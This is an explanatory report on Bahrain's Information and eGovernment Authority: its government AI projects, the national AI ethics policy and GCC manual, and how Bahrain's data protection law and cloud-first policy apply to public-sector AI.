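# Bahrain's Information and eGovernment Authority: government AI projects and ethics guidance

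## What is the Information and eGovernment Authority, and what AI does it run?

The Information and eGovernment Authority (iGA) is the public body that runs digital government in Bahrain, including the national portal, bahrain.bh. Since 2023 it has also led the government's use of artificial intelligence (AI). It builds AI tools and urges ministries to adopt them. It also wrote and supervises the General Policy for the Use of Artificial Intelligence (the General Policy), which has governed how all government entities may use AI since 20 May 2025.

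The iGA offers many ordinary online services for a country of Bahrain's size. Ali Abdulaziz Al Janahi, its deputy chief executive for eTransformation, said at the Bahrain Smart Cities Summit in mid-2026 that the portal offered more than 800 services, according to Gulf Construction's *Bahrain outlines AI-driven digital government plans at Smart Cities Summit* (2026). He also described three main apps: MyGov for individuals, Al Tajer for businesses and the Bahrain App for visitors. In GDN Online's *95pc public services now online* (2026), he put the number of online services at more than 850, or about 95 per cent of all government services.

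The authority's AI work is much smaller than the rest of its work and less visible. Almost all public information about it comes from the government or from newspapers reporting what officials said. The best-documented system on the government's AI page belongs to a different agency.

### Whom the iGA answers to

A royal decree set up the eGovernment Authority in August 2007 and placed it under the Council of Ministers, according to the history on Bahrain.bh. In October 2015, another decree merged it with the Central Informatics Organization to form the iGA.

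Decree No. 57 of 2016 governs whom the iGA answers to, and iGA's *Decrees* lists it as the decree on the authority's "subordination and organization". Two acts from 2023 suggest that the Interior Minister is the responsible minister. In September 2023, the king amended the 2016 decree on the Interior Minister's submission and with the Cabinet's approval. The Prime Minister's Office's *HRH the Crown Prince and Prime Minister issues Edict (20) of 2023* (2023) records that the Prime Minister appointed three iGA directors that year on the Interior Minister's proposal. The iGA is closely tied to the ministry but is more than a department inside it, since it has its own founding decree and chief executive, Mohammed Ali Al Qaed.

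The interior minister, General Shaikh Rashid bin Abdullah Al Khalifa, also chairs the Ministerial Committee for Information and Communication Technology (MCICT), which sets the strategy that the iGA carries out and approved the General Policy. Akhbar Al Khaleej's *وزير الداخلية يشيد بتحقيق المملكة مراكز متقدمة عالميا في تقرير الأمم المتحدة* (2026) reports that the ministers of foreign affairs, transport, cabinet affairs, sustainable development, education and industry attended the committee's meeting of 22 November 2026 with the iGA's chief executive.

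The Interior Minister now proposes the iGA's directors and chairs the committee that approves its policies. Bahrain's *eGovernment Strategy 2016* lists the Interior Minister as an ordinary member of an earlier Supreme Committee for Information and Communication Technology, which a Deputy Prime Minister chaired.

The ICT Governance Committee (ICTGC) has narrower powers. It approves changes to the General Policy and decides on government entities' requests for exemptions. The government does not seem to have published a list of the committee's members, so outsiders cannot tell how independent its decisions are of the iGA.

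### The committee of 2023 and its 177 use cases

The iGA's formal AI role began on 29 March 2023 with an Artificial Intelligence Committee inside the authority. The national portal mentions a "National Research Committee for Artificial Intelligence", which is probably the same body. The Kingdom of Bahrain's *UNESCO's Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Methodology Report* (2025) gives the fullest account of its work. The government carried out the assessment with UNESCO to examine how prepared the country is to use AI ethically.

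The committee reviewed 177 AI use cases with small and medium-sized companies and national bodies. It assessed their benefits, risks, ethical problems, effect on society and fit with national priorities, and mapped where the public sector might use AI. It then compared its assessments with international evaluation models and ranked the opportunities by their relevance to Bahrain's present stage of digital development.

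The result was a list of eight promising fields: schools; hospitals; energy and infrastructure; smart cities; law and security; safety at work; sport and youth; and marketing and the media. Agriculture is not on the list, although one of the iGA's own AI projects is a map of the country's vegetation.

The account does not specify which international models the committee used, how much weight each criterion carried or how any use case ranked. It is therefore hard to tell whether a useful but risky application would have ranked above a safer, less useful one. The committee passed its findings to the iGA, which drew on them for policies and pilot projects.

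Within months, Royal Decree No. 84 of 2023 created a permanent office in the iGA, the Directorate of Innovation and Advanced Technologies. The readiness report dates the decree to October 2023, but the Official Gazette printed Kingdom of Bahrain's *مرسوم رقم (84) لسنة 2023* (2023) on 14 September. The decree is a short amendment that adds a fourth paragraph to Article 2 of the 2016 decree on the iGA.

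The Kingdom of Bahrain says in the readiness report that the directorate's job is to lead the adoption of AI and other new technologies across government. The directorate also trains officials and helps shape AI policy. iGA's *Completion of six initiatives under the National Digital Economy Strategy* (2025) describes it as the government's official unit for AI and emerging technologies, and lists its creation among the first six initiatives completed out of 49 planned through 2030.

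Having one office write policy and support projects makes some sense, because the people drafting the rules know what ministries are trying to build. But an office whose success depends on adoption has little reason to slow it down.

### What the Innovation Hub has produced

The iGA does its practical AI work in the Innovation Hub, a laboratory at its headquarters in Isa Town. According to Bahrain.bh's *Artificial Intelligence*, the hub takes on problems from government entities and prototypes from universities and research centres, applies AI to them, and turns them into pilots or "minimum viable products" (the simplest versions that real users can try).

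Data Talk is the clearest case of a hub project in use. The iGA launched it in November 2026 with Customs Affairs, which is part of the Interior Ministry, at the Jewellery Arabia exhibition. Akhbar Al Khaleej's *هيئة الحكومة الإلكترونية وشؤون الجمارك تدشنان منصة Data Talk للتحليلات الذكية* (2026) reports that the tool draws on the system customs uses to follow sales, clearance and payments at exhibitions. An official asks a question in ordinary Arabic or English, and the tool answers at once with tables, charts and indicators, so nobody has to write a database query or compile a report by hand. Customs managers use the answers to follow operations and judge performance.

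The iGA built Data Talk, and customs is the first government entity to use it. Al Qaed said that other exhibitions and government systems could adopt it later. The head of customs said that reports now take seconds. Neither the iGA nor customs appears to have published how often the answers are right, which matters because users can't tell from a chart alone whether a total is wrong.

Other hub products are at an earlier stage, and students built two of them. iGA launched the AI Talent Program in June 2025 with 14 students from the University of Bahrain and Ahlia University, who spent six months at the authority before their graduation projects (iGA, 2025). It ran the programme with the cloud company Amazon Web Services (AWS), and thirteen students from this first group graduated in February 2026 (iGA, 2026).

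The six from the University of Bahrain made a system to track foreign investment, working on a problem from the government's statistics and population registry. It gathers data on investors, companies and projects in one place, and reports how much money is coming in, from which countries and into which sectors. The seven from Ahlia made a tool for the Ministry of Industry and Commerce. Businesses send in requests to run promotions or discount campaigns, and the tool checks their documents and whether the campaign complies with the rules. The ministry's undersecretary, Eman Ahmed Al Dossary, said that it "will significantly accelerate licensing procedures". This was a prediction, as the programme's stated purpose was to develop prototypes.

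A few months later, Al Qaed told a conference in Singapore about Bahrain's AI-powered services. These included systems for business analytics, document verification and consumer protection, according to the Daily Tribune's *Powers AI Future*. They sound much like the students' projects, but the article doesn't identify them as those projects or confirm that ministries now rely on them.

The iGA has since announced a second group for the AI Talent Program, with 20 students from six universities. Fewer figures are available on training for serving officials. The iGA held a workshop on AI productivity tools for its own employees in April 2025 (iGA, 2025). In November 2026 it opened a course called "AI Pioneers" with the Royal Police Academy. Akhbar Al Khaleej's *الحكومة الإلكترونية والأكاديمية الملكية للشرطة تدشنان البرنامج التدريبي المشترك «رواد الذكاء الاصطناعي»* (2026) reports that the first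 phase is for Interior Ministry staff. The organisers do not appear to have announced how many people will take the course. Tamkeen, the state labour fund, aims to train 50,000 Bahrainis in AI by 2030, but that target covers the national workforce.

### Watching buildings and trees from above

The national portal's AI page describes a system that finds building violations in satellite images, without naming its operator. The system belongs to the Survey and Land Registration Bureau, not the iGA. The Bureau announced it in August 2024 in *AI-Based System for Detecting Changes and Building Violations*.

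The pictures come from the American satellite company Planet Labs. Payne (2024) reports in *Bahrain uses satellite data for urban management* that they cover 850 square kilometres, roughly the whole country, at a resolution of 50 centimetres per pixel. Software from another company, Aetosky, compares high-resolution images to find changes. It sorts them into types, such as an altered building, a modified roof, or a shift in vegetation or water, and produces reports for officials.

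A change may be legal, so somebody has to check whether the owner had a permit. Payne reports that the system has made this checking more effective. The bureau coordinates the work with the Ministry of Municipalities Affairs and Agriculture, so municipal staff presumably follow up in person. Its announcements do not describe who makes the final decision or how an owner can dispute it.

According to Bahrain.bh, the system also detects irregularities in construction quality and electrical loads early. Images at half-metre resolution can't show these directly, so perhaps officials infer them from extra floors and extensions.

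The system is in use, and in August 2025 the Survey and Land Registration Bureau (2025) signed an agreement with Aetosky for a second phase, which aims to train the bureau's staff to run and develop the software and to extend it to other agencies. The bureau's president, Basim bin Yacob Al Hamer, said the first phase had improved monitoring efficiency by more than 60 per cent. This is the only performance figure for any of the projects described here, and it is vague, because efficiency could mean more violations found per inspector, less time per site or more ground covered in a month. The bureau did not give a baseline or a count of false alarms.

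According to Bahrain.bh, AI automatically monitors every palm tree in the country, and the results go to researchers and investors and help to estimate production. The page does not name the operator, the kind of images used or the number of trees. The monitoring could be an iGA project, or it could be an offshoot of the bureau's system, since the bureau lists observing farmland among the uses of its software.

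The Botanical Atlas is definitely an iGA project. The authority's directorate for geographic information systems (software that ties data to places on a map) also built Bahrain Explorer, a public map for finding addresses, schools and hospitals, according to Bahrain.bh's *Geographic Information Systems Projects*. For the atlas, AI helps classify vegetation from satellite images and other remote-sensing data. *Country Reports* describes the resulting maps as showing plant cover by crop type, area and location. The atlas is intended for people who work in agriculture and food production.

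Bahrain.bh describes the atlas in the present tense, as a working system. In March 2024 the atlas won a prize for food security and agricultural technology at the Bahrain Smart Cities Summit. The published accounts give no accuracy figure for the crop classification and no example of a decision about land, water or planting that the maps changed.

### The virtual assistant

The project that would reach the most people is an AI assistant for the government's website and apps. At the summit in mid-2026, Al Janahi said it was "on its way", according to GDN Online, and on 2 July Al Bilad reported in the headline of *جناحي* (2026) that the iGA was about to launch it. As of early December 2026, there is still no sign of a launch.

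A user would ask for help, and the assistant would guide them through an application, leaving the user to act on the guidance. The iGA has not made clear how much personal data the assistant will be able to access. It could explain a form using only the user's question, but it would need personal records to tailor its help. GDN Online also reports a plan to customise services in the main government app to each user's needs. Access to personal records would make mistakes more serious, because they could expose a private file rather than just send someone to the wrong page.

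The iGA has the means to build a virtual assistant. In the iGA's *AWS Bahrain Launches Amazon Bedrock in Partnership with Information and eGovernment Authority*, Al Qaed said that Amazon Bedrock, which offers ready-made generative AI models, would become part of the government's AWS cloud, and he named virtual assistants as one possible use. It is unclear whether the promised assistant will run on Bedrock.

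The chatbots that Bahrain.bh currently lists as notable examples belong to a telecoms company, two banks and a training institute. The public can already use some AI on the government's Open Data Portal, which publishes official statistics. iGA (2025) announced new features for the portal in July 2025, and The Daily Tribune's *Bahrain revamps public data access* described some of them as AI-powered.

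### What the UN ranking measures

Officials often cite Bahrain's ranking in the United Nations E-Government Survey as proof of progress. Bahrain rose from 18th in the world in 2024 to 14th in 2026, with its highest score so far, 94.2 per cent, according to Akhbar Al Khaleej's *الجهات الحكومية* (2026). It had already risen 36 places in the 2024 survey.

The score combines three parts: online services, telecommunications infrastructure and human capital, which covers education and skills. Bahrain came ninth in online services, with 95.5 per cent, and fourth in infrastructure. It scored 87.2 per cent on human capital. Within online services, it got full marks for its institutional framework, public participation and technology adoption, and came 14th for both providing services and digital content. The capital, Manama, came first among 194 cities in a separate index of local online services.

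These are good results for a digital government. They cover whether services exist online and whether people have the connections and skills to use them. None of the parts tests whether an AI system gives correct answers, treats people fairly or keeps their data safe. Technology adoption comes closest, but a government can adopt a tool that works badly. Akhbar Al Khaleej reported that when the MCICT met in November, the Interior Minister counted the use of AI among the developments that the ranking reflects. AI may well have helped improve some services, but a country could rank 14th while using very little of it.

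## What does the guidance ask of government bodies?

A Bahraini ministry that wants to use AI has three documents to consult. The oldest is a set of guidelines for buying AI, which grew out of a World Economic Forum project that Bahrain joined in 2019. Bahrain drafted the second, the Guiding Manual on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Use (the GCC manual), in 2023 for the Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC), a bloc of six Gulf states. The General Policy followed in 2025. All three encourage officials to use AI and to be careful with it.

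### Guidelines for buying AI

The World Economic Forum is the Swiss-based organisation that runs the annual Davos meeting. In 2017 its Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution announced that it would bring governments, companies, start-ups and civil society together to write guidelines for public bodies that buy AI. The British government helped to design the guidelines and tested them. In July 2019 Bahrain agreed to join the trial and send comments, according to a press release in Business Standard, *Bahrain and UK first in the world to pilot new Artificial Intelligence*.

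The organisers wanted governments to buy more AI. According to the release, public institutions were often wary of it because they did not understand it and worried about its complexity. Bahrain's part of the announcement came from the Economic Development Board, which attracts foreign investment. Its chief executive, Khalid Al Rumaihi, used it to promote the country as the region's "testbed" for regulating new technology. The guidelines may still be good, but the board had an interest in keeping technology companies happy.

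The Forum also held a workshop in Bahrain. In The National's *Bahrain readies for AI boom with World Economic Forum*, the iGA's chief executive, Al Qaed, called the guidelines a chance to learn how the government should acquire and deploy AI. Bahrain published them in 2020. The national portal, Bahrain.bh, has carried two versions. One is a 12-page document by the Forum. The other is 20 pages long, and the portal describes it as a guideline developed with the Forum "to regulate" the government's purchases of AI.

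Bahrain's readiness report summarises the guidance. Before buying an AI system, a government entity should check that the system meets legal and ethical standards, and assess the risks of both the vendor and the technology. It should judge competing vendors on ethics as well as technical ability. It then needs approval, which is meant to ensure that the purchase fits national objectives. Once the system is running, the entity should regularly check that it still meets the standards.

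The last step matters more for AI than for most software, because an AI system can get worse without anybody changing it if conditions no longer match the data it learned from. For example, if builders start using a new roofing material, the satellite system that looks for building violations might flag hundreds of legal roofs. A proper review would count how many of the flagged buildings had permits.

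Neither Bahrain nor the Forum appears to have published results from the Bahraini pilot. Useful results would include whether any ministry rejected a product because of the guidelines and which questions vendors could not answer. The government has still strengthened its claim on Bahrain.bh, where it described the country in June 2025 as one of the first to "pilot" the guidelines and by November as one of the first to "implement" them.

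### The Gulf manual that Bahrain wrote

Officials from the six GCC states meet in an eGovernment Executive Committee, which reports to a committee of ministers. The Information & eGovernment Authority's *Bahrain Reviews Guiding Strategy at 25th GCC eGovernment Executive Committee Meeting* (2023) reports that the officials approved an AI ethics guide prepared by Bahrain and sent it to the ministers. The GCC's secretariat was to introduce the guide to senior committees and heads of court across the region. The ministers reviewed it in Muscat eight days later, on 9 November 2023, according to the Oman Observer's *GCC ministerial committee meeting discusses AI ethics*. The readiness report dates the manual to the same day.

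The date when Bahrain adopted its own text is less clear. The Information & eGovernment Authority's *UNESCO launches global report on Bahrain's AI readiness* puts the adoption in 2023, but the iGA announced it in July 2025, alongside the General Policy. Perhaps the earlier date refers to the ministers' decision and the later one to Bahrain's decision to apply the manual at home. In June 2025 the portal still offered the manual only in Arabic, which probably made it harder to use for the foreign companies that supply some of the government's AI. The portal had an English version by November.

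The manual is easy to confuse with an ethics document for AI in prosecutors' work, which Bahrain's Public Prosecution led the work on. Qatar News Agency's *GCC Attorneys General, Public Prosecutors Approve Ethics Document for AI* (2023) reported that the Gulf's attorneys general approved that document in October 2023. The Daily Tribune's *GCC endorses Bahrain's ethical framework for AI* describes a 2024 resolution by Bahrain's attorney general that requires prosecutors to follow it. The government seems to have confused the two texts as well, since the readiness report cites a Daily Tribune article with that title as its source for a sentence about the general GCC guide.

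The GCC manual starts from four values: human dignity; Islamic Sharia and Gulf cooperation; the environment; and human well-being. Its principles follow from these, and each comes with recommendations for applying it. *Bahrain Launches National AI Policy and Adopts GCC Ethics Manual* (Information & eGovernment Authority, 2025) lists the core principles as preserving human autonomy, making systems safe and reliable, promoting justice and non-discrimination, and protecting privacy and data.

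The national portal has a longer list of eleven "core ethical principles", which probably comes from the manual, since its first four items cover the same topics in the same order. The other seven, most of which would fit in almost any AI ethics document, are transparency, accountability, awareness, integrity, sustainability, inclusion and international cooperation.

Integrity is the most specific of the principles. According to Bahrain.bh, AI should not fabricate facts, or exaggerate or distort information in ways that may harm the public. This is a demanding standard for the virtual assistant the iGA has promised, because generative AI models sometimes make things up. An assistant that invented a fee or a deadline would break the principle even if nobody intended it to.

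The accountability principle is harder to apply. It makes developers and users of AI fully responsible for their ethical and legal obligations, but one company may build a system that one agency runs and another relies on. If a false alarm leads a municipality to fine a homeowner, the principle covers both the software company and the officials but doesn't specify which of them should put the matter right.

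The list has changed since June 2025. Bahrain.bh had eleven principles then too, and ten of them covered the same subjects. By November, integrity had replaced the other one, a commitment to "peaceful and just societies". The older list reads much like the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence that UNESCO's member states adopted in 2021, while the newer one deals more with mistakes a government department might make.

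The manual mainly adds its second value, religion and Gulf identity, to the global documents. This value could affect what a public chatbot tells people about marriage or inheritance, for example, and it could conflict with the other values. In June 2025 the portal described the manual as an attempt to balance innovation, "vital national interests", security and individual rights. Officials will sometimes have to choose between these aims, since a camera system, for instance, might serve security but intrude on privacy. The government's summaries of the manual do not rank them.

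Bahrain's work on the manual led to a larger assignment, a single AI strategy for the whole GCC. The executive committee approved the idea and put Bahrain in charge of it at its 27th meeting, in Kuwait, according to The Daily Tribune's *Bahrain to Lead Unified GCC AI Strategy Following Key eGovernment Summit*. At the same meeting, the committee endorsed the ethics guide again and asked Bahrain to organise regional workshops. Al Qaed chaired the next meeting, in May 2026. The Information & eGovernment Authority's *Kingdom of Bahrain Chairs the 28th Meeting of the GCC Digital Government* (2026) lists a regional award, Bahrain's MyGov app and a workshop on UNESCO's ethics recommendation among the agenda items, but does not mention the unified strategy. Bahrain does not appear to have published a draft or a timetable.

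### What the General Policy requires

The General Policy is the document officials are most likely to encounter in their daily work. Its four pillars are legal compliance, the use and adoption of AI, public education and awareness, and local and international cooperation. The first is the only one mainly about restraint, and it ties AI projects to existing laws on personal data and state documents, and to the GCC manual. The second directs government entities to use AI, and the other two are meant to give them the skills and partners to do so.

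A government entity must coordinate its AI projects with the iGA, follow the iGA's standards, audit its systems regularly and keep a human responsible for them.

A ministry that wanted a tool to check the documents in licence applications, like the one students built for the Ministry of Industry and Commerce, would first take the idea to the iGA. According to the iGA, Al Qaed said at the policy's launch that the government wanted to unify and regulate its AI initiatives and investments. One benefit is that two ministries would not pay for the same tool. The ministry would then build or buy the tool to the iGA's standards and keep auditing it once it was running. If the tool wrongly rejected a shop's application, an official would have to answer for the mistake.

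These rules are sensible, and the first could do the most good because it is much cheaper to stop a bad project before it is built. But the iGA, which also promotes AI, would have to be willing to reject projects. The problem with the audit rule is that auditors need to know how many mistakes are too many, and that limit differs between a tool that sorts emails and one that decides who gets a licence.

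The policy refers to a further document, "criteria and procedure for launching and adopting AI initiatives", which should set out what a ministry's project has to show before it can go ahead. The iGA does not appear to have published it. The portal's AI page, as updated in November 2025, linked to the policy, the manual and the procurement guidelines, but not to any adoption criteria. The iGA may be using the criteria internally, in which case the public can't see what standard a project has met, and a company that wants to sell to the government can't prepare for it.

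The procurement guidelines fill part of the gap, since they describe a risk assessment, an approval step and later reviews. However, they are about buying AI, and the government also builds its own, including the customs tool Data Talk, which the iGA made. A system like this could reach users without anyone completing the buyer's checklist, unless the unpublished criteria contain something similar.

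### Principles that pull in different directions

Three of the General Policy's eleven principles promote investment, innovation and intellectual property. The portal's list of eleven principles includes none of these three, so it gives officials the impression of a purely ethical code, although the policy is also a plan for economic growth.

A ministry that refuses to try AI may leave people waiting weeks for a permit that a machine could have checked in a minute, a harm that is rarely counted. The Kingdom of Bahrain describes the policy as a safeguard for transparency, accountability and due process, but transparency can conflict with intellectual property. For example, a business owner may ask why a system turned down an application, and the company that made the system may reply that its workings are a trade secret. The ministry would do well to settle such conflicts in the contract before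 it buys the system.

The policy also reserves "important matters" for human decision. This may be its most valuable safeguard, but it is also one of the vaguest. The policy does not sort AI systems into levels of risk, so officials have to decide for themselves which matters are important.

Most government work falls somewhere between sorting photographs of palm trees, which hardly anyone would mind leaving to software, and deciding on an arrest or surgery, which nobody would want software to do alone. Refusing a request to run a discount campaign is trivial to a ministry that handles thousands of them, but it could ruin a small shop's year. A building violation may sound minor, but the remedy can be demolition. Two ministries could therefore read the same phrase in the guidance, treat similar cases differently and both believe that they had complied.

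It is also unclear how closely the official must review each case before deciding. An official who receives a list of 200 flagged buildings might study each image and permit, or might quickly approve the whole list. A human has made the decision either way, but the rule only protects the homeowner if the official has the time and information to question the software's results.

The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, groups AI systems by their possible impact and places heavier duties on the riskier ones. *AI Governance in the GCC States* (Albous, Al-Jayyousi and Stephens, 2025) treats this as a useful comparison for Gulf governments. Bahrain's draft AI law, which was before parliament when the readiness report came out, is clearer on at least one point. It would ban full reliance on AI in life-critical decisions, which would settle the question for the hospital cases but not for licences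 and building permits.

The vague wording matters more because many of the officials who have to decide what counts as important have little experience with AI. For the readiness report, the iGA had to coordinate nearly 50 other government entities, which the Kingdom of Bahrain acknowledges was difficult. Many participants knew little about AI, some could not see how it related to their sector, and forms came back late or inconsistent. There were also gaps in knowledge within the iGA. As part of the policy's rollout, the iGA has run workshops for ministries, which it describes as sessions on applications of AI in health, education and public services. It is unclear whether they also cover when not to use AI.

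### Is soft guidance enough?

Bahrain's documents fit a wider Gulf pattern that Albous, Al-Jayyousi and Stephens call "soft regulation". They compared national AI strategies and related policies from all six GCC states, published between 2018 and 2024, and found that governments relied more on strategies and ethical principles than on binding rules. Their table of international agreements shows that all six states had signed up to two non-binding texts, UNESCO's recommendation and a 2024 UN resolution on AI, but none had joined the Council of Europe's binding AI treaty.

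The three authors, who work in Kuwait, Bahrain and Dubai, warn of "ethicswashing", where a government publishes lofty principles and does little to enforce them. They also warn that enforcement may be inconsistent.

In her foreword to Bahrain's readiness report, Lidia Brito, then UNESCO's acting head of social and human sciences, wrote that the organisation's AI recommendation also rests on the belief that light-touch regulation is insufficient. She was otherwise positive about Bahrain's progress.

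The criticism applies to Bahrain only in part. Albous and colleagues stopped collecting documents in January 2025, four months before the government approved the General Policy. A duty to audit is firmer than a list of values, whatever its legal force. Albous and colleagues also count one national AI strategy for each Gulf state, but the readiness report says that Bahrain's was still a draft in late 2025. They must have used a different document for Bahrain, so their findings about the region are probably more reliable than anything they imply about Bahrain.

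There is a reasonable case for flexible guidance. Albous and colleagues accept that it can speed up adoption and lets governments fit the rules to local conditions. They also point out that people from the global South have had little say in debates about AI ethics, and a manual that Gulf officials wrote for themselves is one response to that. Other Gulf governments have used the same flexibility to give quite specific advice. For example, Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority has issued separate guidelines on generative AI for government employees and for the public, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

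Risk levels would suit a country as small as Bahrain, where much of the government's AI consists of pilots and student prototypes. A heavy licensing system could end these projects before anyone learned whether they worked. With risk levels, a ministry that knew its tool was low-risk could go ahead with a few simple checks. Under the present wording, a cautious official might put a harmless tool through months of review while a bolder one launches something dangerous.

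Another advantage of guidance is that a government can revise it quickly, but there is no sign that Bahrain has replaced version 1.0 of the General Policy. The copy on the national portal in November 2025 was 15 pages long, and in 2026 the website AI in Arabia also described the policy there as a 15-page document with four pillars. A new version could define "important matters" in a page.

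## How do data protection law and the cloud-first policy bear on government AI?

Most of the hard limits on a ministry's AI come from laws older than the General Policy, whose first pillar requires officials to obey them. The most important is the Personal Data Protection Law (PDPL), Law No. 30 of 2018, which came into force on 1 August 2019. It regulates the "automatic" processing of personal data, so it covers nearly every AI system that handles information about people, although it never mentions AI.

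### Whom the data protection law covers

The Legislation & Legal Opinion Commission's *Law No. (30) of 2018 with Respect to Personal Data Protection Law* (2018) is an unofficial English translation of the PDPL as it stood in January 2019. Under the law, anyone who decides why and how to process personal data is a "data controller", including public entities. A ministry that runs an AI tool on people's records therefore has much the same duties as a bank. A company that processes the data for the ministry, such as a cloud provider, needs a written contract that binds it to the ministry's instructions.

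Article 2 of the PDPL exempts processing "concerning public security" by the Interior Ministry, the Defence Ministry, the National Guard and other security bodies. The exemption applies only when a security body handles the data for public security, so the Interior Ministry as a whole is not exempt. The law would probably give a suspect no rights if the ministry's police used face recognition to look for them, but it would probably apply in full if the ministry used AI to sort applications for a clerical job.

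The ministry's customs arm falls somewhere between ordinary administration and public security. Its Data Talk tool looks like ordinary administration, but the sales and payment records it uses could also help catch smugglers. The law does not define public security or designate anyone to decide what it covers.

The PDPL should cover the promised virtual assistant because running a website for government services is not public security in any normal sense, even though the iGA answers to the Interior Minister. A tool that the iGA ran for the police would be a harder case, because the work would concern public security but the iGA is not obviously a security body.

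### When a ministry may use personal data

Article 4 bans processing without the person's consent unless it is necessary for a contract, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, or a "legitimate interest" that does not conflict with the person's fundamental rights. Consent has to be written, explicit and specific. There is no general exception for public tasks. To train a model on old licence applications without the applicants' consent, a ministry would have to find a legal duty that required it or argue that it had a legitimate interest.

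It would also have to comply with Article 3, which bars controllers from reusing data in ways incompatible with the original purpose. Statistical and scientific uses are compatible, as long as nobody uses the data to support a decision about a particular individual. The ministry could clearly use the old applications to study how long approvals take. Using them to train a model that accepts or rejects new applicants is more doubtful. The data would then support decisions about individuals, but usually not the individuals in the training data, so a lawyer could argue it either way.

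The rules are stricter for sensitive data, meaning information about race, ethnicity, religion, political or philosophical opinions, union membership, criminal records, health or sexual status. Article 5 also requires consent for processing this data, but one of its exceptions lets a public body process it as far as its legal duties require. This gives ministries clearer permission to process sensitive data than they have for ordinary data.

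Some kinds of processing need the regulator's written approval first. These include using biometric data to check someone's identity, video surveillance, and automatically linking files that different controllers hold for different purposes. The rule on linking could matter a lot for the virtual assistant. If the assistant drew on a user's health, traffic and business records to tailor its help, it would probably be linking files this way. The regulator has thirty days to answer a request, and a request it doesn't answer in that time counts as refused.

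### Can people challenge a machine's decision?

Bahrain is mostly wrong to claim in the readiness report that the PDPL gives citizens the right to ask about the use of AI systems in the public sector. Article 18 lets people ask a controller which data about them it is processing, where the data came from, what they are for and who receives them. The controller must answer within 15 working days and can't charge. If the data are the sole basis for a decision that directly affects the person, the controller must also explain how it will use them, in terms an average person can understand, though it may protect trade secrets.

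That would help someone whose application a system had turned down, but not a citizen who wanted to know which AI systems the Ministry of Health runs. The closest thing to a right to that information is in Article 16, which lets anyone inspect the regulator's register of automated processing for free, during office hours and with an employee present. Someone searching the register might find some AI systems, but the entries don't have to mention AI, and a controller that has appointed a "data protection guardian" to check its compliance does not have to notify the regulator of most processing.

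The Kingdom of Bahrain also claims that citizens can challenge automated decisions, which is partly right. Article 22 applies when a decision rests solely on automated processing that assesses a person's performance at work, financial standing, creditworthiness, reliability or conduct. The person can ask for a decision that is not fully automated, and the decision-maker must reconsider for free. Decisions about contracts are exempt if the controller has protected the person's interests in some other way, such as by hearing their view.

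Someone who lost a payment because software misjudged their finances could probably invoke Article 22. The owner of a building flagged by the satellite system probably could not, because the system assesses a roof rather than a person. If a tool blocked a company's discount campaign, the company could not invoke the article either, because only individuals have personal data.

A further problem is that Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If an official approves a batch of automated rejections without reading them, the ministry can argue that the article no longer applies. The General Policy's requirement to keep a human responsible could then weaken the legal right to a proper human review.

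The readiness report goes further, saying the PDPL ensures that nobody faces an automated decision without appropriate safeguards. Under Article 22, however, people mostly have to object after an automated decision has been made, which they can only do if they know it was automated. Article 17 requires controllers to tell people why they are collecting data, but it does not expressly require them to mention automated decisions.

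### Who enforces the law

The PDPL creates a Personal Data Protection Authority with its own budget and a seven-member board. The university, the central bank, the telecoms regulator and business groups nominate most of the members. Under the law, a decree can give the authority's powers to another body until its funding and board are in place. According to DataGuidance, the Ministry of Justice is responsible for enforcing the law and has issued enforcement decisions. The readiness report describes a dedicated authority that already exists, but this seems to be the ministry acting under the authority's name.

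Much of the detail came later, in ten resolutions of 17 March 2022 listed in DLA Piper's *Data Protection in Bahrain*. They deal with matters such as sensitive data and people's rights. One of them, No. 42, covers transfers of data abroad, according to Baker McKenzie's *Key Data and Cybersecurity Laws*.

This arrangement makes one ministry responsible for enforcing the law against the others. A justice minister may be reluctant to punish a cabinet colleague. It is unclear whether any of the enforcement decisions so far concerned a government entity.

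The penalties start with an order to stop the violation. A controller that ignores the order faces a daily fine of up to 1,000 dinars (about $2,650), or up to 2,000 for a second violation within three years, or an administrative fine of up to 20,000 dinars. Fining a ministry is a bit strange, because the money goes to the regulator, which is another public body. The criminal penalties probably worry officials more. Unlawful use of sensitive data, unlawful transfers abroad and skipping a required notice or approval can each bring up to a year in prison, a fine of 1,000 to 20,000 dinars, or both. The limits on fines double for organisations.

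Refusing to reconsider an automated decision is not among the criminal offences in the data protection law. The person affected would have to complain to the regulator or claim compensation for any damage.

### Moving the government to Amazon's cloud

Cloud computing means renting storage and computing power in a company's data centres instead of owning the machines. iGA's *Cloud First Policy* (2017) requires government entities to use it for new IT services and when replacing old ones. An entity can choose an alternative if it shows that the alternative meets a special need, costs less over its lifetime and is at least as secure. The policy is inconsistent, though, because its opening statement only directs agencies to evaluate cloud services whenever they buy IT. The national portal also describes only a duty to "consider" the cloud.

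Before moving data to the cloud, an entity should classify it and choose security controls to match. The policy leaves the classification levels to separate government guidelines and the law on state secrets. It assumes that most government organisations hold comparatively little highly sensitive information and that heavy protection for the rest wastes money. That may be true of secrets, but an ordinary ministry can hold a great deal of personal data that would hurt people if it leaked.

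The policy also opposes "data residency" rules, which keep data inside a country. This conflicts with the PDPL, which came a year later. Article 12 bans transfers of personal data abroad unless the regulator has listed the destination as having adequate protection or has authorised the transfer. Article 13 adds exceptions, such as consent or a contract with the person. The law outranks the policy, so a ministry can't send citizens' files to an AI model in another country just because the cloud policy favours it.

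In 2017 the government chose Amazon's AWS as the public sector's official cloud provider, according to Bahrain.bh's *Cloud Computing*. The iGA reported that 72 government entities had moved more than 70 per cent of their operations and systems to the cloud by the end of 2021, and that four bodies, including the tax office, by then ran entirely on it. *Bahrain's cloud-first success story* later put the share of the government's workload in the cloud at more than 85 per cent. It was written by Khalid Al Mutawah, who has been a deputy chief executive of the iGA, and Liam Maxwell, who works for AWS, so the figure comes from the customer and the supplier, who both have reason to present the move as a success.

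Amazon may not supply all of this, since the government has at least one other large supplier, Microsoft. The iGA backed up the emails and files of 44 entities that use Microsoft 365 (iGA, 2024).

The move makes AI much easier to adopt. A ministry whose records are already with AWS can try a model through Amazon Bedrock without buying servers, and it pays only for what it uses. The cloud policy directs entities to use the cloud for testing and development. This suits the Innovation Hub, where a group of students can build a prototype and find out in weeks whether an idea works.

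It also makes AWS harder to leave. A ministry can switch from one Bedrock model to another fairly easily, but changing hosts would mean moving the data, rebuilding the connections and retraining the staff. AWS even helps train the students who build the prototypes. Each new tool makes leaving a little harder, and no single ministry has much reason to consider the combined effect.

### Iran's strikes on the data centres

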